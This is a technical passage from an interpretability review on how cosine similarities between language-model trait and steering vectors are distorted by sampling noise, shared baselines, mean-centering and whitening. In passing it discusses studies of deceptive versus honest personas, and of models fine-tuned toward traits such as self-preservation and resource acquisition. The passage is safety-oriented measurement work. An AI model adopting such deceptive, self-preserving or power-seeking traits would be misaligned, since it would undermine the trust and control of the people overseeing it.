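If two concepts have a true cosine of 0.8, vectors built from 8 stories each will have a cosine of about 0.34. A low cosine between vectors from small samples is therefore poor evidence that two traits are distinct. This holds even when the vectors classify well, because many different directions can separate the same two groups of texts. The 8-story vectors ranked a story showing the concept above one showing its opposite 81 to 93 percent of the time.

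Vectors for some concepts are noisier than others. Zeng and colleagues found cosines of at least 0.91 between random halves of their data for most of their steering vectors, but only 0.45 to 0.84 for the emotion and spatial vectors they built from images in two of their three models. A cosine of 0.45 between halves implies an r of about 0.62 for the vector from all the data. Even if such a vector had the same true direction as its counterpart from text, their measured cosine would probably not exceed about 0.8. Braun found that behaviors were harder to steer reliably when the activation differences for single examples agreed less in direction with their average. Vectors for these behaviors may also have misleadingly low cosines with other vectors, because a stable average requires more examples when the differences disagree.

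In Kuli's experiment, shared speakers inflated the original cosines, but the cosines between separate speakers understate how close the emotion directions are. The angry vector from one half of the speakers had a cosine of only 0.65 with the angry vector from the other half, so a cosine of 0.60 with surprise is nearly as high as it could be. The happy vectors from the two halves had a cosine of 0.60 with each other and 0.59 with surprise.

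Dividing the measured cosine by √(r₁r₂) corrects for noise only if the errors in the two vectors are independent. If the vectors share baseline responses, the division also enlarges the part of the cosine that comes from shared noise, and the result can exceed 1.

### Moral foundations and unrelated concepts

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured how much a shared baseline matters in a real model. Moral foundations theory divides human moral concerns into six kinds, called foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Reblitz-Richardson wanted to know whether a language model has a single direction for moral content or a different one for each foundation.

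The study uses 40 pairs of sentences per foundation, 32 for finding the direction and 8 for testing it. Each pair has a moral sentence and a neutral counterpart. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the candidate pairs from hand-written examples. Reblitz-Richardson ran the pairs through OLMo-2 1B, which has 16 layers and activations of 2,048 coordinates, and averaged the activations over each sentence. For each foundation, he then trained a linear probe, a classifier that scores a sentence by a weighted sum of the coordinates of its averaged activations. The foundation's direction is the probe's list of weights, not a difference of means.

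For comparison, he trained probes in the same way for six concepts that have little to do with morality or each other: sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Each concept again had its own matched twins. He also contrasted six non-moral concepts with a single pool of 40 neutral statements. The table gives the mean cosine similarity between the directions in each set of six at layer 7.

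| Concepts | Baseline | Mean cosine | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | One pool of 40 neutral statements | 0.53 | 0.51 to 0.55 |
| Non-moral | Matched twins | 0.013 | 0.005 to 0.020 |
| Moral foundations | Matched twins | 0.24 | 0.22 to 0.25 |

The values and intervals come from 200 random resamples of the training pairs. Without resampling, the figure for the moral foundations is 0.26. The resampled figure is lower because each resample repeats some pairs and omits others, which makes the directions noisier.

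So for unrelated concepts, changing only the baseline can move the mean cosine from near 0 to above 0.5. In the formula, 0.53 would correspond roughly to an offset slightly larger than the spread of the concepts. The match is only rough because the formula describes differences of means, not probe weights. Some of the 0.53 may also come from shared sampling noise. With groups of about this size, noise alone would give differences of means a cosine near 0.5. Resampling doesn't remove this effect, because all six probes still share one neutral pool each time. Splitting the pool among the concepts would show how much of the similarity is due to noise.

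The mean cosine is 0.223 higher among the moral foundations than among the non-moral concepts with matched twins (interval 0.202 to 0.244). Noise in the non-moral directions is an unlikely explanation, because it would have to shrink their cosines about twentyfold, and even the 8-story vectors of Scherbakov and colleagues lost only a little more than half. All 15 cosines between moral foundations at layer 7 are positive, from 0.19 to 0.33. The mean was 0.06 in the untrained network and rose to 0.34 within the first 5,000 steps of training, so most of the similarity depends on something the model learns. The first principal component holds 39 percent of the variance of the six directions, but when the cosines are roughly equal, this share follows from the mean cosine.

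The results are similar in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model and in OLMoE, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. All three models come from the same developer and have comparable training data, so the results could differ in other model families.

The size of the similarity depends on how one computes the directions. At layer 0, the mean cosine among the moral foundations is 0.22 with probe weights and 0.41 with differences of means. For the same foundation, the directions from the two methods have a cosine of about 0.7. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that differences of means keep more of what the foundations have in common, while probes concentrate on what identifies each one. Trait vectors are differences of means, so 0.41 is the more relevant figure. However, he reports the comparison with non-moral concepts only for probe weights. The near-zero cosine of those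 concepts might also rise with differences of means, so the gap between them and the moral foundations could be larger or smaller than 0.223.

Reblitz-Richardson's attempted replication is less convincing for a different reason: its vectors all have the same neutral baseline, so one would expect positive cosines even from unrelated concepts. He took 30 short descriptions of moral violations from an independent psychological database, five per foundation, and computed differences of means in the 7-billion-parameter model. The mean cosine was 0.42 to 0.62, depending on the layer. He attributes the high values to the small number of descriptions, but independent noise from small samples would lower the cosines. A shared offset or shared noise in the baseline seems a better explanation.

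The study also does not establish whether the common component is moral or emotional. Sentences about cruelty and betrayal are usually more emotional than their neutral twins. Sentiment is the only emotional concept among the six non-moral ones, which include tense and number, so the comparison can't show whether emotional concepts resemble each other. Reblitz-Richardson describes a control using emotional but non-moral concepts with matched neutral twins, but says he did not run it. If sentences about grief, stage fright and winning a race also gave directions with a mean cosine of about 0.25, there would be little reason to call the component moral.

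### Whether the offset means something

A shared offset is arguably a real difference between the trait responses and the baseline rather than an artifact, and the model may well use it. Lu and colleagues were looking for this kind of difference when they contrasted the default assistant with role-played characters.

Kuli's results suggest that a shared component can affect behavior. When he added the angry vector to Moshi's activations, an emotion classifier gave the resulting speech an average probability of 0.33 for happy and only 0.18 for angry. Removing half of the component that the emotion vectors share raised the probability for angry to 0.29 and lowered the one for happy to 0.16. Removing all of it reduced the probability for angry to 0.02. The happy vector also lost most of its effect, as the probability for happy fell from 0.50 to 0.21. He rescaled the vectors to the same length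 each time, so a change in length does not explain the weaker effect. Producing angry speech seems to require some of the shared component, along with enough of what distinguishes anger from happiness.

The same results show why a shared component should be named carefully. Anger is unpleasant and happiness is pleasant, yet their vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.69 when Kuli used all ten speakers. The component they share with surprise is probably high arousal, the energy in an excited voice. The sadness vector was built against the same neutral baseline but was not as close to any other emotion's vector, so the baseline alone does not explain the pattern. If Kuli had studied only anger and other agitated, unpleasant emotions, he could easily have mistaken arousal for unpleasantness.

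The offset these vectors share can be real and useful without being a direction for bad behavior. It could equally represent role-play, strong emotion or any other departure from ordinary answering. A researcher can narrow down the possibilities by building vectors for desirable traits, such as courage or generosity, from equally vivid responses and the same baseline. If the offset only separates vivid responses from neutral ones, the good-trait vectors should be about as similar to the bad-trait vectors as the bad-trait vectors are to each other. If the bad-trait vectors are clearly more similar to each other than to the good-trait vectors, that offset alone cannot explain the difference.

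## Mean-centering and what it can no longer test

The obvious remedy for a shared offset is to subtract it. Mean-centering subtracts the average of a reference set from every vector before the comparison:

v′ᵢ = vᵢ − r

The reference average r determines what mean-centering removes. Some researchers average the model's activations over ordinary text, and others average the vectors in their own study. They could also average over an independent set of neutral traits, such as formality or talkativeness. If a study covers only undesirable traits, subtracting its own average removes whatever those traits have in common, including any real direction for bad behavior.

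### Subtracting the average activation

Centering was common for word embeddings before anyone used it for steering. Mu and Viswanath (2017) found in *All-but-the-Top* that the length of a vocabulary's mean word vector is about a sixth to a half of the average length of the individual vectors. In word2vec, the mean vector has length 0.69 and the individual vectors average 2.04. The earlier formula for raw activations then predicts an average cosine of roughly 0.11 between two random words, close to the 0.13 that Timkey and van Schijndel measured.

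Mu and Viswanath subtracted this mean and then removed the two or three directions with the most remaining variance, which largely tracked word frequency. Cosines between the processed vectors agreed better with human similarity judgments in 13 of 14 comparisons, but accuracy on word analogies rose by only about 0.4 percent. Mu and Viswanath suggest the gain was small because solving an analogy already involves subtracting one word vector from another, which cancels part of what the vectors share.

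In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to steering vectors built from examples of a behavior but not of its opposite. They averaged GPT-2 XL's activations over stories in one genre and checked which words ranked highest for the resulting vector. The vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports all had the same top five words, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After they subtracted the average activation over a sample of training text, the top words included "enchanted" and "magical" for fantasy and "victorious" for sports.

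Mean-centering also improved vectors for simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. At layer 15 of GPT-J-6B, average accuracy over six tasks rose from 29.2 to 45.7 percent. Centering did not help at every layer, and differences in anisotropy between layers did not seem to predict where it helped.

For comparing traits, this kind of centering amounts to using ordinary text as a shared baseline. The genre vectors still share an offset from ordinary text to the average story, so the shared-baseline formula applies to them.

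Mean-centering does not help when trait vectors are already differences between activations, because the average activation has already canceled. Subtracting it again can raise their cosine similarity. If the average activation in the three-coordinate example is (0, 0, 100), the malice vector changes from (1, 4, 8) to (1, 4, −92) and the sycophancy vector from (−4, 1, 8) to (−4, 1, −92), which raises their cosine from 0.79 to 0.998.

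### Subtracting the traits' own average

Centering on the study's own traits works differently. If every trait has the same baseline b, then

vᵢ − v̄ = (mᵢ − b) − (m̄ − b) = mᵢ − m̄

where v̄ is the average trait vector and m̄ the average of the trait means. The baseline disappears, and so does any sampling error in its estimate. This solves both problems that a shared baseline causes, but it also fixes the average similarity in advance.

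To see why, take k unit vectors with the same cosine c < 1 between every pair, and let ū be their average.

1. The dot product of any one vector with ū is s = (1 + (k − 1)c) / k, because ū contains that vector once and the other k − 1 vectors once each. Averaging this over all k vectors shows that ū · ū is also s.

2. The dot product of two centered vectors is (uᵢ − ū) · (uⱼ − ū) = c − s − s + s = c − s, which works out to −(1 − c) / k.

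3. The squared length of a centered vector is 1 − 2s + s = 1 − s, or (k − 1)(1 − c) / k.

4. Dividing the dot product by the squared length cancels both k and 1 − c and leaves a cosine of

−1 / (k − 1)

After mean-centering, the pairwise cosines no longer depend on the original cosine c. Seven vices end up with pairwise cosines of −0.17 whether they started at 0.9 or 0. With 24 traits, the result is −0.04.

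Mean-centering two vectors of equal length always gives them a cosine similarity of −1. The average of the malice and sycophancy vectors is (−1.5, 2.5, 8), so centering turns them into (2.5, 1.5, 0) and (−2.5, −1.5, 0). The third coordinate, which supplied all of their similarity, becomes zero regardless of what it represented.

Real trait vectors do not all have the same cosine with one another, but they still add up to zero after centering. If the centered vectors have equal lengths, their cosines must average exactly −1/(k − 1). If the lengths differ, the average can be higher but never lower. A researcher can still compare pairs to find out whether malice is closer to cruelty than to sycophancy, but cannot find out whether all three share a direction. Low or negative cosines after this kind of centering are therefore not evidence against convergence.

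Brain-imaging researchers face the same trade-off. Many subtract each small region's average response to all conditions before correlating the patterns for different conditions, according to *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses* (Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues, 2013). *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression* reviews a related step, removing the brain's overall signal. In modeling studies, this step created negative correlations that the original data did not contain. It is harder to tell whether this happens in real recordings, because there is no clear gold standard for comparison.

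Centering can also be the right correction. Lee and Kable (2018), in *Simple but robust improvement in multivoxel pattern classification*, showed that common ways of estimating the response to a single trial make different categories look spuriously alike within a scanner run, and that subtracting each run's mean improved classification. Their simulations showed that the estimation procedure could create the common part. With vectors for a set of vices, the source of the common part is in dispute.

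### Balanced and neutral reference sets

Subtracting the mean of a reference set that includes more than vices can remove a shared offset without necessarily removing a badness direction. Suppose each trait vector is the sum of three perpendicular parts: an offset that all traits share, a badness part that all vices share and that virtues have in reverse, and an individual part with a squared length of 1. The individual parts of different traits are also perpendicular to one another. Neutral traits have no badness part.

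In one case, the offset has a squared length of 3 and the badness part has a squared length of 1, while in the other, the offset has a squared length of 4 and no badness part exists. The pairwise cosines between four vices are 0.8 in both cases, so the raw cosines do not distinguish them. The table gives the cosine between two vices after centering on different reference sets.

| Reference set | With a badness part | Without one |
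|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The four vices | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| The four vices and four virtues | 0.47 | −0.14 |
| Twenty neutral traits | 0.51 | 0.05 |

The balanced set of vices and virtues can show whether vices differ consistently from virtues, but not whether the vices share anything of their own. Suppose the four virtues share a component with a squared length of 4 and the vices share only the offset. The reference average then moves toward the virtues, so the centered vices all point away from them, and the cosine between two vices is again 0.47.

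The twenty neutral traits would give 0.05 in that situation. They can be used to test whether the vices share something that neutral traits lack. That shared feature could be vividness rather than badness, unless the neutral traits are as vivid as the vices.

A small neutral set brings back some of the shared-baseline problem. Its average contains a little of each neutral trait's individual part, so subtracting it adds the same component to every vice vector. If the individual parts of the n neutral traits are as large as those of the vices, unrelated vices have an expected cosine of 1/(n + 1). Twenty neutral traits give the 0.05 in the table, and five would give 0.17.

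Unequal numbers of vices and virtues also distort comparisons between the two groups. If a third of a large reference set are vices and the rest are virtues, the average lies closer to the virtues. In the case with a badness part, the cosine is then 0.64 between two vices and 0.31 between two virtues, although both groups are equally coherent. Vices might therefore look more alike than virtues just because the researcher included fewer of them.

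Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model a nearly balanced set of personas. Eight were deceptive, such as a spin doctor, seven were honest, such as a fact checker, and one was a default assistant. The model answered ten questions under two versions of each persona's instructions. The researchers averaged the activations for each persona and subtracted the mean of all 16 averages from each one. The first principal component, the direction along which the centered vectors varied most, cleanly separated the deceptive personas from the honest ones. The default assistant lay near the honest group.

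A second set, with five sycophantic personas, five non-sycophantic ones and a default, gave a similar separation. In each analysis, the researchers found a consistent difference between two groups they had chosen as opposites. They did not compare deception with sycophancy in either analysis, which the convergence claim requires. Mahadik and Skapars also combined the two sets and trained classifiers on the leading components. In many cases these classifiers transferred better between datasets than classifiers trained on raw activations. This is some evidence for common structure, but classifiers that use several components can transfer even if the two vices don't share a single direction.

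### Fine-tuned models that all drift the same way

Hunter and colleagues found a shared offset when they looked for their behavioral clusters of traits in a model's activations. They fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each on a different trait, using an earlier version of their data. For each copy, they measured how the average layer-31 activation on 50 neutral prompts had shifted from the original model's. All 276 pairwise cosines between these 24 shifts were positive, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84. Even traits as different as caring about humans and acquiring resources moved the activations in broadly similar directions.

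They attribute most of the similarity to drift along a shared axis that makes up 52 percent of each direction's norm, but they do not specify whether this means length or squared length. If the remainders are unrelated, the typical cosine between two directions is 0.52², or about 0.27, in the first case and 0.52 in the second. Both figures are slightly too high, because an axis estimated from 24 directions fits each of those directions a little too well.

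"Norm" ordinarily means length, and the lowest cosine, 0.09, also makes that reading more plausible. If every direction had 52 percent of its squared length along the axis, two directions with a cosine of 0.09 would need remainders with a cosine of about −0.90. If the 52 percent refers to length instead, the remainders would need a cosine of only −0.25. This check is rough because the share surely varies between directions. The highest cosine, 0.84, requires similar remainders on either reading, so those two traits must share something besides drift.

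Hunter and colleagues then projected out the drift axis, removing each direction's component along it. Projecting out the average direction makes the remaining vectors sum to zero, as subtracting the average does. The two operations give identical results when the original vectors all have the same length and every pair has the same cosine. The remaining cosines therefore cannot show whether the 24 traits have anything in common.

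After mean-centering, cosine similarities can still show whether some pairs of traits are more opposed than others. Hunter and colleagues tested this and found that traits their behavioral analysis predicted to be opposite were no more opposed in the activations than random pairs (p = 0.68). Of six behavioral factors, only the one they call empathy reappeared in the activations more clearly than expected by chance.

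The result is only moderate evidence against the simple idea that opposite behaviors have opposite directions. Some of the predicted opposites, such as self-preservation and effort, are not opposite in meaning. Neutral prompts also give a model little opportunity to be spiteful or seek power, so they may bring out the general effects of fine-tuning more than the traits themselves.

The study also suggests a better reference set. In a separate behavioral experiment with newer models, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of each model on data built like the trait data but meant to instill no particular trait. Measuring activations in copies like these and subtracting their average shift would remove most general effects of fine-tuning but could leave a direction common to the traits.

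Subtracting the average of three neutral fine-tuning runs would probably leave some drift in place. Across traits and models, the behavioral changes from neutral fine-tuning correlated at only 0.46 with the average changes from trait fine-tuning. Using only three runs would also add similarity. If the neutral runs differed from one another as much as the trait runs do, even unrelated traits would have a cosine of 1/(n + 1), which is 0.25 for n = 3.

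### Emotions measured from the average emotion

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues centered a much larger set of vectors, one for each of 171 emotions, such as calm or desperation. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each emotion. They averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onward, averaged the results across each emotion's stories, and subtracted the mean over all the emotions.

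Similar emotions, such as fear and anxiety, had similar vectors. Pairs of pleasant and unpleasant emotions, such as joy and sadness, had negative cosines. The first principal component held 26 percent of the variance and the second 15 percent. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, positions along the first component correlated with pleasantness at 0.81, and positions along the second correlated with arousal at 0.66.

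With 171 vectors, centering forces the average cosine only to about −0.006, so the arithmetic alone explains almost none of the negative values. But centered vectors are measured from the average emotion rather than from an emotionless state, so a negative cosine between joy and sadness means only that they differ from that average in opposing directions. In Kuli's recordings, even happiness and anger had similar vectors when measured from a neutral voice. The emotions in Sonnet 4.5 might likewise share a large component relative to unemotional text, but centering would hide it.

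This objection applies less to the principal components. The analysis measures variation around the mean, so subtracting the same vector from every emotion vector changes neither the components nor their correlations with pleasantness and arousal.

The vectors still affected the model's choices after their average was removed. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities and computed a chess-style rating for each activity. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. In Kuli's experiment, by contrast, emotion vectors lost much of their effect without their shared component. This may be because Kuli used only four emotions, so subtracting their average also removed a good deal of each one, whereas the average of Sofroniew and colleagues'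 171 emotions contains very little of any one.

Lu and colleagues also centered their vectors. For each model, they subtracted the mean role vector from each of the 377 to 463 role vectors before computing principal components, and they did the same for their 240 traits. Their Assistant Axis is the default assistant's mean vector minus the average role vector. If the role vectors were measured from the default assistant instead, their shared offset would be the negative of this axis.

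### Removing the main directions of neutral text

Sofroniew and colleagues added a step that deals with uneven variance rather than with the mean. They had noticed that influences unrelated to emotion sometimes affected how strongly text activated their vectors. They collected activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the principal components that together held half the variance. If p₁, p₂ and so on are these components, each with length 1, the corrected emotion vector is

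w = v − (v · p₁)p₁ − (v · p₂)p₂ − …

In the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates, removing the dominant coordinate would raise the participation ratio from 26 to 4,095 and reduce the standard deviation of a chance cosine from about 0.2 to 0.016.

This step can preserve a shared direction that centering would delete, but only if the direction varies little in neutral text. A direction for bad behavior may vary too much. Lu and colleagues found that the components of their persona space accounted for 19 to 34 percent of the variance in ordinary assistant responses. If neutral transcripts vary in the same way, removing half of their variance could also remove some of what distinguishes personas. Whitening is milder because it shrinks such directions without deleting them.

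Sofroniew and colleagues report that projecting out high-variance directions in neutral text reduced token-to-token fluctuations, but that their qualitative findings also held without this step. Those directions are therefore unlikely to explain the arrangement of the emotions. This comparison does not test the effect of subtracting the mean, and the negative cosines between joy and sadness may well depend on that subtraction.

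### When centering makes similarity less accurate

It is usually hard to tell whether centering has made cosines more accurate, because nobody knows how similar two traits should be. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) was able to compare cosines with survey data from the Pew Research Center. Robbani gave Mistral-7B descriptions of 169 demographic groups, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29, measured the cosines between the resulting activations, and tested whether groups with similar activations also gave similar survey answers.

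These vectors were raw activations, not differences, so their mean had not canceled. The mean's length was 95 percent of the average length of the individual vectors. The formula for raw activations predicts a typical cosine of 0.95², or about 0.90, which matches the median Robbani found at layer 17. The data therefore look well suited to centering.

The groups came in six types, each combining two attributes. The table gives the rank correlation between the model's and the survey's distances at layer 17, for all types together and for the three types in which Robbani tested centering separately.

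| Groups compared | Raw | Centered |
|---|---|---|
| All types together | 0.185 | 0.301 |
| Age and party | 0.455 | 0.375 |
| Education and income | 0.490 | 0.454 |
| Race and religion | 0.072 | 0.033 |

Centering raised the correlation for all groups together but lowered it within each of the three types tested. Robbani concludes that the overall gain came from putting different types on a common scale, not from arranging the groups within a type better, so he did not use centering in the rest of the study. The drops are fairly small and cover only three of the six types, so they do not show that centering usually lowers the correlation within a type.

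The losses have a plausible geometric cause. When a large mean dominates all the vectors and their lengths are similar, the angle between two vectors depends mostly on the distance between their endpoints. After centering, it depends on their directions from the center. Two groups very close to the center can then have a large angle between them even though their activations are nearly the same. For example, the points (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) are only 0.14 apart and have a cosine of 0, while (10, 0) and (10, 3) are 3 apart and have a cosine of 0.96.

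The trait vector for a mild vice may lie close to the average of the reference set, where small errors can turn its centered vector in almost any direction. Its low cosines with other vices would then be weak evidence that it doesn't resemble them.

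## Whitening and the choice of how to measure angles

Mean-centering shifts every vector by the same amount, so activations still vary far more in some directions than in others. Whitening evens out this variation by shrinking the directions along which activations vary a lot and stretching those along which they vary little. The variance is then equal in every direction, which also means the coordinates are uncorrelated.

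### The whitened cosine

Let S be the covariance matrix of a set of activations. Its off-diagonal entries measure how much pairs of coordinates vary together. The whitening matrix is S^(−1/2), the inverse square root of S. Multiplying a vector by this matrix divides the vector's component along each principal direction by the activations' standard deviation in that direction.

For two trait vectors u and v, the dot product after whitening is uᵀS⁻¹v, where uᵀ is u written as a row. The whitened cosine is therefore

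cos_w(u, v) = uᵀS⁻¹v / √((uᵀS⁻¹u)(vᵀS⁻¹v))

Infinitely many other matrices also whiten the data. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) explains that they differ only by a rotation, which leaves all dot products unchanged, so the choice between them does not affect cosines. The version with the symmetric square root is called ZCA whitening.

Suppose u = (10, 1, 0) and v = (10, 0, 1). The dot product is 100 and both squared lengths are 101, so the raw cosine is 0.99. If the three coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 100, 1 and 1, whitening divides the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the others unchanged. The vectors become (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and their cosine is 0.5.

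The remaining 0.5 comes from the first coordinate, which the vectors share. Whitening shrinks this component relative to the others but does not remove it. If the component is an offset from a common baseline, it still inflates the cosine.

Whitening can even make a shared offset more prominent, because it gives a small difference in a low-variance direction as much weight as a large difference in a high-variance one. Suppose the variances are 1, 100 and 100, and the vectors are (1, 10, 0) and (1, 0, 10). Their raw cosine is about 0.01, but whitening turns them into (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), which have a cosine of 0.5.

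### Standardizing each coordinate

A simpler correction, standardization, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation and ignores correlations. When the coordinates are uncorrelated, as in the examples above, it is equivalent to whitening. Standardization also deals well with rogue dimensions, since these are single coordinates.

Standardization fails when the dominant direction runs across many coordinates. For example, two coordinates might each have a variance of 1 and have a correlation of 12/13, or about 0.92, with each other. The vectors (3, 2) and (2, 3) also have a raw cosine of 12/13. Standardization does not change this cosine, because the variances are already equal. Whitening lowers it to 0, because the vectors are similar only along (1, 1), where the data have 25 times as much variance as along (1, −1).

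Standardization needs much less data than whitening. With 3,584 coordinates, a researcher has to estimate 3,584 variances to standardize, but about 6.4 million variances and covariances to whiten.

### Whether a network fixes its own angles

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) points out that a network's behavior doesn't always determine the angles between its internal vectors. Whitening therefore doesn't necessarily distort angles that the model really uses. Suppose a layer produces a vector h and the next layer computes Wh. For any invertible matrix D, we can replace h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹. The output stays the same, since WD⁻¹Dh = Wh, but the dot product of two vectors u and v changes from uᵀv to uᵀDᵀDv. In the first example, dividing the first coordinate by 10 and multiplying the weights applied to it by 10 would lower the raw cosine from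 0.99 to 0.5 without changing the output.

The whitened cosine does not change. The covariance of the new activations is DSDᵀ, and

(Du)ᵀ(DSDᵀ)⁻¹(Dv) = uᵀS⁻¹v

Cain tested how much raw cosines can change in two small trained image classifiers. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, one such replacement changed the cosine between two images' activations by 0.13 on average without changing any predictions. In a convolutional network that recognizes objects, the average change was 0.05. A stronger distortion, which stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, raised the average change to 0.08 and changed the nearest neighbor of more than a third of the images.

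These replacements took place at a single layer, directly before a linear classifier. A transformer's residual stream allows far fewer replacements, because every block reads from it after a normalization step. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides an activation by its length. *QuaRot* (2024) explains that one can rotate the whole residual stream and adjust the weights to match without changing the output, because a rotation preserves length. It also preserves cosines. Stretching some directions would change the length, and so would generally change the output.

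*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) considers another freedom, inside attention. Transforming the query vectors and applying the inverse transformation to the key vectors leaves the attention weights the same. This makes cosines between queries arbitrary but does not change the residual stream. Cain's argument is therefore weaker for trait vectors than its general form suggests, and Cain lists residual pathways and normalization among the untested complications. Even a well-defined cosine can be a poor measure of what two traits have in common.

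Rotations affect standardized cosines because they change which directions count as coordinates. Whitened cosines have the advantage of staying the same under both rotations and the more general replacements.

Yao and colleagues also distinguish difference vectors from the weights of linear probes. When activations change from h to Dh, a difference vector v becomes Dv, but probe weights w must become (D⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same scores. The formula for probe weights therefore uses S in place of S⁻¹. Using S⁻¹ for probe weights, like those in Reblitz-Richardson's study of moral foundations, would increase the distortion from uneven variance instead of reducing it.

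### An inner product from the vocabulary

An inner product is a rule for computing dot products, and therefore angles. Whitening uses the one defined by S⁻¹, but there are others. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) derives its inner product from a principle about meaning.

By its last step, a language model has turned the text so far into a vector λ. It also has a fixed vector γ, called the unembedding, for each word in its vocabulary. The dot product λ · γ is the word's score, and the scores determine the probability of each possible next word. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by (A⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the scores unchanged but can change the angles between the unembeddings. Training depends only on the probabilities, so it gives no reason to prefer one set of angles to another.

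Park and colleagues propose that concepts which can vary freely should be perpendicular. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They call such concepts causally separable and an inner product that makes them perpendicular a causal inner product. To find one, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing that it is French reveals almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. If γ̄ and γ̄′ are the directions for two concepts among the unembeddings, this leads to

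⟨γ̄, γ̄′⟩ = γ̄ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the unembeddings over the vocabulary, with every word counted equally. Counting words by how often they occur in real text could bring in accidental correlations, for example if French texts were mostly about men. The principle does not determine the inner product completely. It leaves one free scale factor for each dimension, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these factors, so they use the simplest choice.

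Trait vectors are differences between activations, so at the last layer they are the same type of vector as λ. The corresponding inner product for them is uᵀ Cov(γ) v, without the inverse. Adding u to λ changes each word's score by u · γ, and uᵀ Cov(γ) v is the covariance, across the vocabulary, between the score changes that u and v cause. The causal cosine of two trait vectors is therefore the correlation between their effects on the scores. If the malice and sycophancy vectors raise and lower the scores of the same words, their causal cosine is high, no matter how much either direction varies in ordinary text.

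This interpretation holds only at the very end of the model, but researchers usually take trait vectors from the middle layers, and later layers can still change a vector's effect. The principle also poses a problem for the convergence claim. A speaker can apparently be malicious without being sycophantic, and vice versa. If that makes the two traits causally separable, an exact causal inner product would make them perpendicular by definition, regardless of any evidence from the model.

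Perpendicular vectors are not strong evidence for the principle either. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this approach, reports that the same perpendicularity appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. This is expected because unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of equally important dimensions are almost perpendicular anyway.

### Which variation to equalize

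The earlier calculation of chance cosines used the covariance of differences between unrelated concepts. Whitening with that covariance reduces the standard deviation of a chance cosine to about 1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. Most researchers instead use the covariance of activations on some collection of text, which works equally well only if concepts differ mostly along the same directions as individual texts do. Ordinary web text, answers to the study's own questions and the model's vocabulary would give somewhat different covariances.

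The researcher must also decide whether the covariance used for whitening should include the differences between conditions. The total covariance of pooled malicious, sycophantic and baseline responses includes the differences that the trait vectors represent, so whitening with it shrinks those differences. The within-condition covariance avoids this because it measures each response from the mean of its own condition.

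The choice of covariance can determine the result. Suppose four vices have pairwise cosines of 0.8 after whitening with the within-condition covariance. Each vice has a trait condition and a baseline condition of equal size, and all four pairs of conditions have the same midpoint. Whitening with the total covariance instead lowers the cosines to 0.48 if the two conditions in each pair are 4 within-condition standard deviations apart, and to 0.11 if they are 12 apart, so the vices appear less related when their conditions are better separated.

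In the extreme case, the covariance contains only differences between conditions. Boudjemaa, Kalle and colleagues (2025), in *Whitening Spherical Gaussian Mixtures in the Large-Dimensional Regime*, whiten clustered data using a matrix built only from the cluster means. If no mean is a linear combination of the others, this makes them all perpendicular, whatever their original angles. That is the purpose of the method, because perpendicular means make the clusters easier to estimate. In a study of trait similarity, it would determine the result in advance, much as subtracting the traits' own average does.

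A milder version of this problem affects trait scores. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) measures how far activations extend along many persona vectors and whitens the scores, so that correlated personas don't count twice when it ranks them. The covariance matrix has only as many rows as there are personas, so it is comparatively easy to estimate. But whitening removes the correlations between scores, which are partly the similarity that a test of convergence is supposed to measure.

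### Ridge regularization and sample size

Whitening gives the greatest weight to the directions with the smallest variances, which are the ones for which the estimated covariance matrix S is least reliable. The usual safeguard is ridge regularization, which replaces S with S + εI, where I is the identity matrix and ε is a positive number. A direction with variance λ then has weight 1/(λ + ε) instead of 1/λ. If ε is very large, the weights are nearly equal and the result is close to the raw cosine, but if ε is very small, a direction can dominate the result because the sample badly underestimates its variance.

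The effect of a given ridge ε depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying all activations by 10 multiplies their variances by 100, so the same ε becomes a hundredth as large relative to the variances. It makes more sense to set ε as a fraction of the average variance and to report the cosines for several fractions.

A ridge does not make up for a lack of data. With n samples, after subtracting the mean, the estimated covariance has nonzero variance in at most n − 1 directions. Even several samples per dimension leave some distortion. In an example from *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026), 5,000 random points in 768 dimensions are whitened with a covariance estimated from those same points, and the standard deviation of their lengths is 0.649 instead of the correct 0.707.

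Boudjemaa and colleagues derived a formula for the effect of whitening on angles when the numbers of samples and dimensions are both large. The formula applies, for example, to two equally common clusters whose means have length 1 and a cosine of 0.8, with a noise variance of 0.1 in every coordinate. In this example, perfect whitening with the covariance of the cluster means would reduce the cosine to 0.

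| Samples per dimension | Cosine of the whitened means |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0 |
| 10 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.68 |
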